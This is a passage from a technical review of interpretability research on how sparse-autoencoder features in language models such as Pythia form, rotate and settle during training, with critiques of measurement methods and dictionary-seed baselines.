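The time from first appearance to peak varied considerably among emergent features, and the study concludes that gradually and abruptly forming features coexist. This measure can make a feature's formation look slower than it was. If a feature's norm reaches 90% of its maximum by step 2,000 and then rises slowly until step 100,000, the feature counts as slow. Some abrupt appearances are also misleading, because a crosscoder occasionally represents one concept with different features at different stages of training, each with a sharp start and end.

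Most emergent features in Pythia-160M have a decoder norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Ge and colleagues cite this as evidence that features persist, but it also limits how late they can form. Of the 32 checkpoints, 11 come before step 1,000. A feature that is below the threshold at all 11 must be above it at 20 or more of the remaining 21 to exceed 60%, so it must cross the threshold by step 2,000, which is 1.4% of the way through training. On a linear time axis, most emergent features therefore appear almost at once, although many continue to strengthen for much longer.

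More complex features tend to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word or token) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme), based on the ten strongest examples of each. The correlation between this rating and the time of the peak was 0.309 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.12 to 0.48), which accounts for about 10% of the variance. Complex features might start as early as simple ones but take longer to reach full strength.

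Ge and colleagues found the same two patterns in two Pythia-160M models trained from other random seeds, and again when they fitted the crosscoder to a different text collection, FineWeb-Edu. In a Stanford GPT-2, emergent features also began to rise around step 1,000. Only this repeat tests whether the timing depends on Pythia's training settings, such as the learning-rate warmup that ends at step 1,430. Researchers could also use the Stanford models to measure how steep the rise is, because these models have a checkpoint every 50 steps between steps 100 and 2,000, far more than Pythia has in that range.

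### Birth rates and long-lived features

Stecher and colleagues count new features instead of measuring their strength. They report that the number of new features per training step falls about 40-fold over the first 1% of training, but the gaps between their checkpoints also grow, from 1,000 steps to 9,000 and then to 30,000. Even if the model never gained a feature, and two independent SAEs always disagreed by the same number of features, the number of features wrongly counted as new per step would fall ninefold from the first gap to the second and 30-fold from the first to the third.

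Dividing by the number of comparisons instead of the number of steps removes this effect. The appendix gives the necessary counts, but in birth events summed over four layers. Each sampled position on which a newly born feature is active counts as one event.

| | Steps 0–1,000 | Steps 1,000–10,000 | Steps 10,000–143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Pythia-160M, birth events | 1,288,000 | 154,000 | 91,000 |
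| per step | 1,288 | 17 | 0.7 |
| per comparison | 1,288,000 | 154,000 | 23,000 |
| Pythia-410M, birth events | 1,414,000 | 287,000 | 82,000 |
| per step | 1,414 | 32 | 0.6 |
| per comparison | 1,414,000 | 287,000 | 21,000 |

From the first period to the second, births per comparison fall by a factor of 8 in Pythia-160M and 5 in Pythia-410M, and they fall again afterwards. Neither a constant number of false births nor a steady rate of real ones can produce this decline, since a steady rate would give nine times as many births in the second comparison as in the first. The slowdown therefore looks real, but per comparison it is much smaller than 40-fold.

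Part of the fall may mean that later features are narrower, not fewer, because a feature active on 2,000 positions counts as much as 20 features active on 100 each. The number of false births could also shrink as training proceeds, if SAEs agree better on a trained network than on a random one. Counting the births between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint would test this, but the repeats with other random starts don't include that count.

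Stecher and colleagues call a feature a persistent carrier if its lineage is present at four or more of the six checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards. They find 51 carriers in Pythia-160M, 37 of which already exist at step 1,000, and 49 in Pythia-410M, 29 of which do. About a third are weakly active even in the random network. They conclude that the model's most durable features are established in the first 1% of training.

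This result follows partly from the definition. A feature born after step 40,000 can't be present at four checkpoints, so a carrier has only three possible birth dates, and step 1,000 is one of them. The share of carriers born by step 1,000 rises from 73% to 86% when Stecher and colleagues require five checkpoints, and to 100% when they require all six. They read this as a stronger signal of early commitment, but a feature present at all six checkpoints is present at step 1,000 by definition. The 73% is more informative because later births could have lowered it.

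Features that fire broadly at step 1,000 are far more likely to last than those that fire narrowly. Stecher and colleagues rank features by firing entropy, which is high when a feature spreads its activity over many tokens. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the top quarter survive to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the bottom quarter, and in Pythia-410M the figures are 38% and 0.4%. Some of this gap may come from the dictionaries. Each SAE is trained on so little data that broad features appear in it much more often than narrow ones, which makes the SAE more likely to learn them again at the next checkpoint.

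The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. Pythia-160M has 3,198 live features at step 1,000, so 43% of the top quarter would be about 340 unbroken lineages, but the paper counts only 37 features present at all six checkpoints. The birth events lead to a similar conflict. A live feature is active on at least 100 positions, so 91,000 events can account for at most 910 births after step 10,000. The final checkpoint has 2,408 live features, so about 1,500 of them should trace back to step 10,000 and count as carriers. Some of these figures must use narrower definitions than the text gives, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

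Late in training, the number of live features in layer 11 of Pythia-160M fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's validation loss kept improving. A tenfold larger SAE training budget gave almost the same number of live features at the end (38 instead of 37), so undertrained dictionaries are not the cause. The activations had collapsed into few dimensions. The two checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart, so they don't show whether the collapse was sudden or gradual.

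### From random to coherent features in a bilingual model

Outside Pythia, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, studied LLM-jp, a family of models trained mainly on English and Japanese. They trained a separate SAE at each checkpoint and did not match features between them. Instead, they measured how the whole population changed. They call a feature mixed if neither language accounts for more than 90% of its strong activations. They also score how consistent its meaning is:

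$$R = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{semantic}}}{H_{\text{token}}}$$

$H_{\text{token}}$ is the entropy of the feature's activity over tokens, and $H_{\text{semantic}}$ is the entropy after grouping tokens with similar meanings. In the paper's example, 50% of a feature's activity is on "dog", 40% on "cat" and 10% on "hat". With "dog" and "cat" in one group, $H_{\text{token}}$ is 0.41, $H_{\text{semantic}}$ is 0.14, and the score is 0.66.

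At layer 14 of the 3.7-billion-parameter model, most features are mixed and incoherent until the model has processed about 400 million tokens. Between 400 million and 4 billion tokens, they become coherent and specific to one language. One feature from this period responds to "give", "gave" and "given", and another to Japanese names of countries. After that, the share of mixed features rises again while coherence scores stay high, because features now respond to words with the same meaning in both languages.

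In Pythia, 400 million to 4 billion tokens correspond to steps 190 to 1,900, when emergent features begin to grow. The full LLM-jp run is about seven times as long as Pythia's. If the match isn't a coincidence, the start of feature formation depends on the amount of training so far, not on the fraction of the run completed. Two model families are too few to establish this.

An earlier version of the work, *How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025), used six checkpoints of the 1.8-billion-parameter model between steps 10 and 988,240. Inaba and colleagues labelled 100 features by hand at each checkpoint. Token-level features became more common first and concept-level features later, while the share of uninterpretable features fell steadily. SAE-Track found the same order, but it found token-level features already in the untrained network, whereas Inaba and colleagues found mostly random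 activation patterns at the earliest checkpoints. Depth may explain part of the difference. Inaba and colleagues analysed layer 12 of 24, while Xu and colleagues' main results come from layer 4 of 24, where the token's original vector has passed through fewer layers.

Population shares can't show how fast any single feature forms. If every feature appeared in one step, but at different times, the shares would still change smoothly.

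### A final dictionary applied to earlier checkpoints

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report the most abrupt feature formation. They trained one SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 24 earlier checkpoints. The inputs were 26,074 exam questions, each represented by the hidden state at its last token. The SAE has 512 features and allows only one to be active per question. A language model labelled the features with concepts such as "Newton's laws applications".

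Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and by another 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell 32 points by step 30,000, rose 56 points by step 40,000, and was above 99% at the end of training. Some concepts in physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active from the earliest steps, but none in history, biology, chemistry or business were active until about step 10,000.

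Sharp thresholds are likely because only one feature is active per question. A feature counts as active only if it responds more strongly than the other 511 on at least one question, so a small change in relative strength can switch it from inactive to active. Early in training, the activations for different questions may also be so similar that the same few features always respond most strongly. The measure doesn't check whether a feature is active on the right questions.

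A larger problem is that the SAE fits only the final model. When He and colleagues tried the same approach on the readout of Pythia-160M, a dictionary trained on the final checkpoint reconstructed the early ones poorly. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that a low score from such a dictionary may mean either that the feature is absent or that the model represents it in a rotated or split form that the fixed encoder can't detect. They therefore also train an independent SAE at each checkpoint of their image models and use the higher of the two similarity scores. Feature directions in Pythia change sharply around step 1,000 and continue to rotate afterwards, so the fixed SAE probably dates many features too late. The 32-point fall may have a similar cause, since Sawmya and colleagues suggest that one explanation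 is a reorganisation of the model's representations.

They also report a threshold in model size, with the share of active concepts below 5% in models with up to 160 million parameters and about 95% at 410 million. To apply the 12B model's SAE to smaller models, they rotated each model's activations to match those of the 12B model as closely as possible. The match is poor for the smallest models. At 14 million parameters, the correlation between the small model's pairwise cosines and the 12B model's is only 0.34, and it rises sharply from 410 million onwards. The jump in active concepts may therefore occur because the alignment starts to work at that size, and the smaller models could hold many of the same concepts in a different arrangement.

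### Why the verdicts differ

A single hypothetical feature can lead to all these conclusions. In the table below, its strength rises quickly at first and then slowly, while its direction turns towards its final direction. The last row is strength times cosine, which is the response of an encoder that points in the final direction.

| Step | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
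| Strength (share of maximum) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Cosine with final direction | – | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Response of final encoder | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

A crosscoder would show an emergent feature that starts around step 1,000 and peaks at step 40,000. Matching by firing pattern would record a birth in the first 1,000 steps and nothing afterwards, provided the feature is already active on enough tokens. The final SAE would not detect the feature until much later. If the feature's strongest competitor responds at 0.5, the feature is inactive up to step 10,000 and active at step 40,000, which looks like a late jump. In the progress measure of Xu and colleagues, a feature that ends with 5% of the squared length would add 0.002 at step 1,000, 0.012 at step 2,000 and 0.05 at the end, a gradual increase that is too small to pick out among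 the other changes.

The conclusions also describe different things. Xu and colleagues call formation gradual because each feature's curve rises slowly, while Ge and colleagues report that many curves begin to rise around step 1,000. Both can be true, because thousands of features may begin to form within the same short period and then take tens of thousands of steps to mature.

Järve and colleagues found that features in their image models often change the layer in which they are easiest to detect, mostly early in training and more often towards earlier layers. If language models do the same, studies that follow features within one layer may also count a feature as newly formed when it has only moved there from another layer.

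## How far feature directions rotate and when they settle

A feature's decoder vector can keep rotating after the feature has reached full strength. Estimates of when the rotation stops depend heavily on which checkpoints researchers compare.

### Three measures of drift

Let $d_t$ be a feature's decoder direction at checkpoint *t*, scaled to length 1, and let *T* be the last checkpoint. The cosine to the final direction, $d_t \cdot d_T$, measures how close the feature is to where it will end up. It equals 1 at the last checkpoint by definition. The cosine to the previous checkpoint, $d_t \cdot d_{t-1}$, measures how much the direction turned in the latest interval. The full matrix contains the cosine for every pair of checkpoints *s* and *t*:

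$$C_{st} = d_s \cdot d_t$$

Its last column is the cosine to the final direction, and the entries right next to its diagonal are the cosines between neighbouring checkpoints.

Suppose a direction makes 100 turns during training, one per checkpoint. Each turn has a cosine of 0.99 (about 8 degrees) and goes in a random direction, so

$$d_{t+1} = 0.99\, d_t + 0.14\, u_t$$

where $u_t$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $d_t$. To compare $d_{t+1}$ with some earlier direction $d_s$, take the dot product of both sides with $d_s$. The last term averages zero, because $u_t$ is as likely to point away from $d_s$ as towards it. Each turn therefore multiplies the average cosine by 0.99, and after *n* turns it is $0.99^n$. In 1,024 dimensions, most individual features stay within a few hundredths of this average.

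The similarity to the final direction is then 0.37 at the start, 0.61 halfway through and 0.90 ten checkpoints before the end. The feature never settles, although these values resemble those of one that settles late. If training continued for another 100 checkpoints, its direction would move just as far again. The table compares this feature with two hypothetical features that do settle.

| | Cosine to previous checkpoint | To final: start | After 25 turns | After 50 | After 75 | After 90 |
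|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | 0.99 throughout | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Slowing drift | 0.982 for 50 turns, then 0.998 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| One early turn | 0.37 once, then 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three features start about equally far from their final direction. A feature is settling when its direction turns less per step, which the cosine to the previous checkpoint measures directly. Under steady drift, the cosine to the final direction rises ever more steeply until the end, so a curve that levels off near 1 well before then is an indirect sign that the drift has slowed. In the full matrix, steady drift produces a band of high values of constant width along the diagonal, whereas a single turn produces two square blocks of high values with low values between them.

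Checkpoints are unevenly spaced, which makes the cosines between neighbouring checkpoints harder to compare. If a feature direction turns randomly, the cosines over successive intervals multiply, so $-\ln(\cos)$ divided by the number of steps gives a rate comparable across gaps of different lengths. A cosine of 0.9 over 15,000 steps means one-fifteenth the rate of the same cosine over 1,000 steps.

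A feature direction may rotate more slowly late in training because it has reached a position that is stable under the loss, or only because Pythia's learning rate falls and late steps move the weights less. Continuing the run at a constant learning rate would separate the two explanations.

### Drift after the meaning is stable

Xu and colleagues used their warm-started SAEs on layer 4 of Pythia-410M-deduped to measure the cosine between each feature's direction during training and its final direction. Early in training, the cosines vary widely between features and most are low. As training continues, the whole distribution moves towards 1.

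The curves of individual features can be divided into three phases. During initialization and warmup, the cosine is low or hardly changes. It rises quickly in the emergent phase and levels off at a high value in the convergent phase. Steady drift can't produce this leveling off, so these features do slow down. The curves have a similar shape in four deeper layers of the same model, in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, and in two Stanford GPT-2 models.

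Xu and colleagues call a feature formed from the checkpoint at which it acquires the meaning it keeps until the end of training, so a feature that responds to the same token throughout counts as formed from step 0. More surprisingly, when they traced the paths of the decoder vectors, they found that formed features were still moving noticeably and that their directions stabilised fully only late in training.

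Warm starts make this result more convincing because they rule out a new random initialization as the cause of the movement, although continued SAE training might explain some of it. The evidence comes mainly from the published plots, which show that formed features move, but the text gives no average angle or rate for them.

People also judge whether a feature has formed by reading its top-activating examples. A feature can keep those examples and still gain or lose tokens on which it is weakly active, so some of the drift in formed features may accompany small changes in their firing patterns. Comparing the full firing patterns at two checkpoints would show how much of the drift occurs without these changes.

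### The turn near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues computed the full matrix, averaged over features, for the emergent features of a 98,304-feature crosscoder on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Around step 1,000, the directions change so much that those from before are nearly orthogonal to those from after. They then turn more slowly, and the final directions still have a notable similarity to those just after this change.

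This remaining similarity alone doesn't show that the features slowed down. Steady random drift with a cosine of 0.99 per 1,000 steps would leave a similarity of 0.24 between steps 1,000 and 143,000, which is more than six standard deviations above chance in 768 dimensions. The contrast in rates is better evidence, because the sharp turn happens between checkpoints at most 1,000 steps apart, while the later turning is gradual even though the last checkpoints in the fit are much further apart.

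The change at step 1,000 is less clearly a rotation. A feature can rotate only if it exists at both checkpoints, and an emergent feature has almost no decoder norm before step 1,000. Because absent features keep a small positive norm and cosine similarity ignores length, the similarity can always be computed, even if the early vector doesn't represent anything.

Growth alone can then look like rotation. Suppose that the decoder vector at step 512 is a meaningless remainder of length 0.05. By step 2,000 the feature has formed and adds a component of length 0.5, perpendicular to the remainder. The cosine between the two decoder vectors is

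$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.05}{0.05 \times \sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.05^2}} \approx 0.10$$

which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. No feature turned in this example. A feature appeared where there had been none.

The fitting procedure could make the remainders look like a real early direction. When a feature's gate is closed on every token at some checkpoint, its decoder vector for that checkpoint doesn't affect the reconstruction error, so the vector keeps the direction it had when the gate closed. Since each feature starts the fit with the same decoder vector at all 32 checkpoints, the remainders at different early checkpoints may resemble one another. The matrix would then contain early and late blocks of similar directions, as if the feature had rotated from one direction to the other.

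Ge and colleagues describe the entries as projections between feature directions, which suggests that they scaled the vectors to length 1. Without that scaling, a tiny early vector would have a tiny projection whatever its direction. An average near zero could also result from large positive and negative cosines canceling out across features. Plotting the distribution of cosines, restricted to checkpoints where a feature's norm exceeds 0.3, would resolve both issues.

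Initialization features offer a better test of rotation because they exist both before and after step 1,000. If their directions also turn there, the model must be rearranging representations it already has. The published matrix covers only emergent features, so it doesn't show whether this happens. Two other results suggest that models do rearrange existing representations, though neither shows a sharp turn at step 1,000 in the features of a middle layer. Xu and colleagues found that some formed features responded to the same token from step 0 and still moved, and He and colleagues found that a dictionary fitted to the final readout of Pythia-160M fails on early readouts.

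The safest conclusion from the matrix is therefore that the final directions of emergent features are partly in place soon after step 1,000. The near-orthogonality before that point probably occurs at least partly because the features are absent.

### Firing patterns that settle before directions

Stecher and colleagues compared when firing patterns and decoder directions settle in the roughly 50 long-lived features per model that they call carriers. For each carrier, they correlated its activations at every checkpoint with those at the final checkpoint, step 143,000, and took the cosine between the corresponding decoder directions. At step 1,000, the firing patterns already correlate highly with the final ones, but the directions are almost unrelated to theirs. The cosine with the final directions rises over the rest of training.

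That rise is measured against the final direction, so steady drift could produce it. Stecher and colleagues also measured the change between consecutive checkpoints. The change in firing patterns falls to within 5% of its lowest level by step 1,000, while the change in direction keeps shrinking across the whole run. Steady drift would produce larger changes between later checkpoints, because they are further apart. The rotation of these features therefore appears to slow down over a much longer period than the change in their firing patterns.

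The selection of carriers favors the finding that firing patterns settle early. Matching neighbouring checkpoints by firing pattern, with a minimum correlation of 0.5, removes features whose firing patterns change a lot, but it doesn't limit how far a direction may turn. The selection doesn't guarantee the finding, because a chain of correlations above 0.5 could still link two very different patterns. Even so, the finding applies only to these carriers, which make up about 2% of the live features at the end of training in Pythia-160M.

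Firing patterns at step 1,000 also help predict which features will become carriers. Stecher and colleagues gave a logistic classifier six properties of each feature's firing pattern, such as how broadly it fires. The classifier ranked a future carrier above another feature about 80% of the time in Pythia-160M and 83% in Pythia-410M. Only four of the 37 features it ranked highest in Pythia-160M became carriers, though chance would give fewer than one. The classifier didn't use decoder directions, so this test doesn't show that early directions are less informative.

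### Restoring early directions in the final model

To measure how much the change in direction matters, Stecher and colleagues ran a transplant test. They replaced each carrier's final decoder direction with its direction from step 1,000, in all four measured layers at once, and left the language model's weights unchanged. They then passed the activations through the altered SAEs and measured how much higher the model's loss on text was, in nats, than with the unaltered SAEs.

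| Change to the carriers | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Restore decoder directions from step 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Restore encoder vectors from step 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Remove the carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Stecher and colleagues conclude that most of the carriers' effect on the model depends on directions the model learns after step 1,000. Restoring the early directions raises the loss at least as much as removing the features does. For Pythia-160M, the difference is within the uncertainty, as the 95% interval for removal is 0.51 to 1.26 nats.

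A wrong direction can easily do more harm than no direction. If a feature has activation *f*, setting it to zero leaves an error of length *f*. Replacing its direction $d$ with $d'$ leaves an error of length

$$f\,\lVert d - d' \rVert = f\sqrt{2 - 2\,(d \cdot d')}$$

which is 1.41*f* when the two directions are perpendicular. The replacement gives a smaller error than removal only if their cosine exceeds 0.5. Almost any unrelated direction would therefore produce a high cost in this test, including one that has nothing to do with the model at step 1,000.

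This is a serious problem because the SAEs at the two checkpoints were initialized randomly and separately, and decoder vectors can stay close to their initial directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE whose explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most of its decoder vectors had barely changed direction. SAEs whose decoder vectors had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random initial directions also performed competitively on several evaluations.

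Suppose two SAEs learn the same feature, and each decoder vector is 0.8 times its own random start plus 0.6 times the feature's true direction. The random starts are almost perpendicular to each other and to the true direction, so the cosine between the two decoder vectors is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The transplant would then do more damage than removal, even though the model's own direction hasn't moved. Stecher and colleagues trained their SAEs only briefly, so their decoder vectors may still contain a considerable part of their random starts.

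Dictionary noise can't easily explain why the cosines to the final direction rise during training, because noise that was equally large at every checkpoint would lower them all. The rise must come from the model, or from dictionaries that match each other more closely on a trained network than on an early one. A transplant between two SAEs trained on the final checkpoint would show how much of the 0.96 and 0.61 nats comes from the dictionaries alone.

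The encoder result needs a similar control, but it fits the idea that the activations rotated and each new encoder followed them. Firing patterns were stable, so if the activations had also stayed in place, the encoder vectors from step 1,000 should still have picked out roughly the right tokens, and restoring them should have done little harm.

The transplant is also weak evidence about readable features. In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues split the carriers by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 19 low-confidence carriers, many of which respond to broken characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Removing the other 32 raised it by 0.001 nats. The same low-confidence features probably account for most of the loss increase in the transplant. Some carriers also formed after step 1,000, so it is unclear which direction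 the test restored for them.

Activations can be studied without comparing dictionaries, and those in layer 11 of Pythia-160M still changed substantially late in training. Stecher and colleagues computed the effective rank of each measured layer's activations, which equals *n* when the variance is spread evenly over *n* perpendicular directions. In layer 11, it fell from 84 at step 80,000 to 28 at step 120,000 and 13 at the end. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the largest coordinate of the activations shrank from 108 to 15, while their average length grew from 62 to 99. The remaining variance moved mostly into directions that the readout uses. The other three measured layers showed no comparable collapse in effective rank, so a single settling time for directions wouldn't describe even this one small model.

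### Rotation during post-training

Post-training, which adapts a pretrained model to particular tasks, starts from a network that already has features, so every later direction has a meaningful starting point. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) measured drift without a dictionary. They took 50 examples of a labelled concept, such as images that contain a zebra, scaled each activation to length 1 and averaged them. The direction of this average is the concept's axis, and its drift is 1 minus the cosine between the axes at two checkpoints. Axes are averages of whole activations, so their drift isn't directly comparable to the drift of decoder directions.

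Tang and colleagues applied this measure to three training runs:

| Training run | Starting point for drift | Axis drift | Approximate angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of CLIP, an image–text model | Epoch 10 | 0.65–0.87 in the last block | 70–83° |
| PPO on Qwen2-VL, a vision–language model | Base model | About 0.026 in the last layer | 13° |
| GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model | Base model | Below 0.000007 on average in every measured layer | Below 0.3° |

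PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, which adjust a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The PPO run lasted 200 steps on questions about images and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed. Nearly all the drift occurred in the last of five measured layers. The GRPO run made 750 updates on 500 mathematics problems and raised accuracy on held-out problems from 51.2% to 53.6%. For CLIP, Tang and colleagues measured drift from epoch 10 because the random network has no meaningful concept axes. Emergent features in Pythia also lack meaningful directions before step 1,000.

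For scale, they fitted axes to two separate sets of 50 images of the same concept within a single model. The axes differed by 0.014 on average, so the PPO drift is less than twice the difference that a new sample of images would make. But this comparison may understate how reliably the method detects drift. If the same examples define the axis at every checkpoint, most of the sampling error cancels, which would explain how the GRPO drift could be thousands of times smaller than 0.014.

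An axis can also drift only slightly while the part that distinguishes its concept changes a lot. An average activation includes a part common to all inputs. If the concept-specific part makes up only 2.6% of the axis's squared length, it could turn by 90 degrees while the common part stayed fixed, and the drift would be just 0.026. This is a realistic possibility for Qwen2-VL, because the regions that Tang and colleagues fitted around its concepts barely separated examples of a concept from other images, scoring about 0.51 where 0.5 means no separation.

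Subtracting one group's average activation from another's removes what the two groups share. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) did this for 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, and compared the base model with a public version trained with GRPO. The cosine between the two models' difference directions averaged 0.453 over 28 layers, with a minimum of 0.173. A linear classifier fitted to each model still separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly.

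The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole gap between the two studies. Nabi also compared each prompt's complete activation in the two models, and the average cosine similarity in the last layer was only 0.49. The training runs probably differed substantially. Nabi didn't train the public model and had no intermediate checkpoints, so the comparison can't show when the directions rotated or which part of that model's training rotated them.

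## How much of the measured rotation comes from the dictionary

A fitted decoder direction depends on the model and on the dictionary's random initialization, training budget and choice of checkpoints. Some of the dictionary factors produce measured drift when the model hasn't changed, and others hide drift that did occur. Most can be tested by varying them while holding the model fixed.

### Two dictionaries for one checkpoint

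The seed baseline is how much feature directions differ between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint from different random starts, and it is large. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Only 42% of features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times larger, the figure was 30%.

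The cosines fall into two groups, close matches and partners with little in common, so the average describes few individual features. Even a close match is loose for a drift study, since a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of 46 degrees. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight, and many of these unmatched features had clear interpretations.

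Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the baseline feature by feature. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. The SAEs saw the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random start. For each feature *i* in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction:

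$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7 \Big\}$$

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionary is smaller and the test ignores the encoder.

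Stable features also contribute more to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing *N* stable features with removing 4*N* unstable ones, using more unstable features because each is active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable features). Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more. A drift study can therefore leave out the unstable features without losing much of what the model uses.

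The unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, with an effective rank of 59–65% of the full space against 80–81%. The main directions of the region they occupy in one SAE also describe the corresponding region in another SAE well, so different SAEs apparently find the same region and divide it along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly from every random start, but directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that dividing a shared region differently can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all of them in GPT-2.

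A newly trained SAE could learn different axes within an unchanged subspace, and comparing single directions would then show a rotation. Comparing the subspaces avoids this error. If $P_t$ projects onto the subspace that a group of features spans at checkpoint *t*, then $\lVert P_t d_s \rVert^2$ is the share of an earlier unit direction $d_s$'s squared length that still lies in that subspace. A share near 1, combined with a low cosine between $d_s$ and its matched direction at *t*, indicates that the axes changed within the same subspace.

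Longer SAE training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% when Gerasimov and colleagues increased training to 10 billion tokens. In their comparison on the same GPT-2 layer, the type of SAE made a bigger difference.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
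| Learned threshold per feature (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| *k* largest activations (TopK) | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

Xu and colleagues used the ReLU design, which suits a study of drift, although it explains less of the variance.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, reduce the disagreement by tying each encoder vector $w_i$ to its decoder vector. Consider an SAE with a single feature that rebuilds an activation perfectly, so that $x = (w \cdot x)\,d$. Then $x$ must be a multiple of $d$, and substituting $x = \alpha d$ gives $w \cdot d = 1$. Ordinary SAEs leave this product free, and for many features it is close to zero. Aligned training forces it to equal 1 by computing the encoder vector from a free vector $a_i$:

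$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i$$

Two aligned SAEs with 65,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B from different random starts, resembled each other more than two standard SAEs did. The difference appeared early in SAE training and lasted throughout. That test used a finished model, and early checkpoints may be harder cases.

Early dictionaries are probably less reproducible than later ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply and unstable features dominated. A seed baseline measured at the end of training will therefore understate the noise at step 0, and probably at step 100. Independently trained SAEs could show low similarity between early and late directions only because the early dictionaries are the least reproducible.

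With a baseline at both checkpoints, one can roughly correct for this. Treat each fitted direction as a mixture of the model's direction and an independent random error. If two fits at checkpoint *s* have an average cosine of $b_s$, and two fits at checkpoint *t* have $b_t$, the errors shrink the cosine between the checkpoints by a factor of $\sqrt{b_s b_t}$, so

$$\cos_{\text{model}} \approx \frac{\cos_{\text{measured}}}{\sqrt{b_s\, b_t}}$$

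With baselines of 0.5 at the early checkpoint and 0.8 at the late one, the correction raises a measured cosine of 0.40 to 0.63 and lowers the estimated rotation from 66 to 51 degrees. The correction makes sense only for features that have a real match, and it fails if the errors at the two checkpoints are related, as they are whenever the dictionaries share a starting point.

### Inherited starting points

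Giving dictionaries the same random start makes them more similar for reasons unrelated to the model. The decoder vectors in the earlier example, made up of 0.8 times a random start and 0.6 times the true direction, had a cosine of only 0.36 when the starts differed and the model hadn't moved. With the same start, they would have a cosine of 0.64 even after the model's direction turned by 90 degrees, so the similarity would be higher in the case where the model rotated more.

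This has already misled researchers. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposed building every decoder direction as a weighted average of data points, in practice the centres of activation clusters, and reported more stable dictionaries. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that both runs in such a comparison start from the same cluster centres. Their decoders are therefore identical before training, while those of the ordinary SAEs used for comparison start from different random weights.

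Brzozowski and Chung separated the two factors on layer 6 of Pythia-160M and on an image model. The table gives the average distance (1 minus the cosine) between matched directions in two trained SAEs, so lower values mean more agreement.

| SAE and starting point | Pythia-160M | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, different starts | 0.200 | 0.433 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 0.243 |
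| Ordinary, shared start | 0.112 | 0.068 |

The advantage comes entirely from the shared start, and the archetypal constraint reduces it. In a longer run on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts. The distance from each direction to its nearest counterpart fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while ordinary SAEs reached 0.17. They use "stability" for agreement at the end of training and "stabilization" for convergence between runs with different starts. Only stabilization shows that the data determine the result. Their tests cover one language-model layer and one class of images, with default settings, but the flaw they found in the original comparison doesn't depend on those choices.

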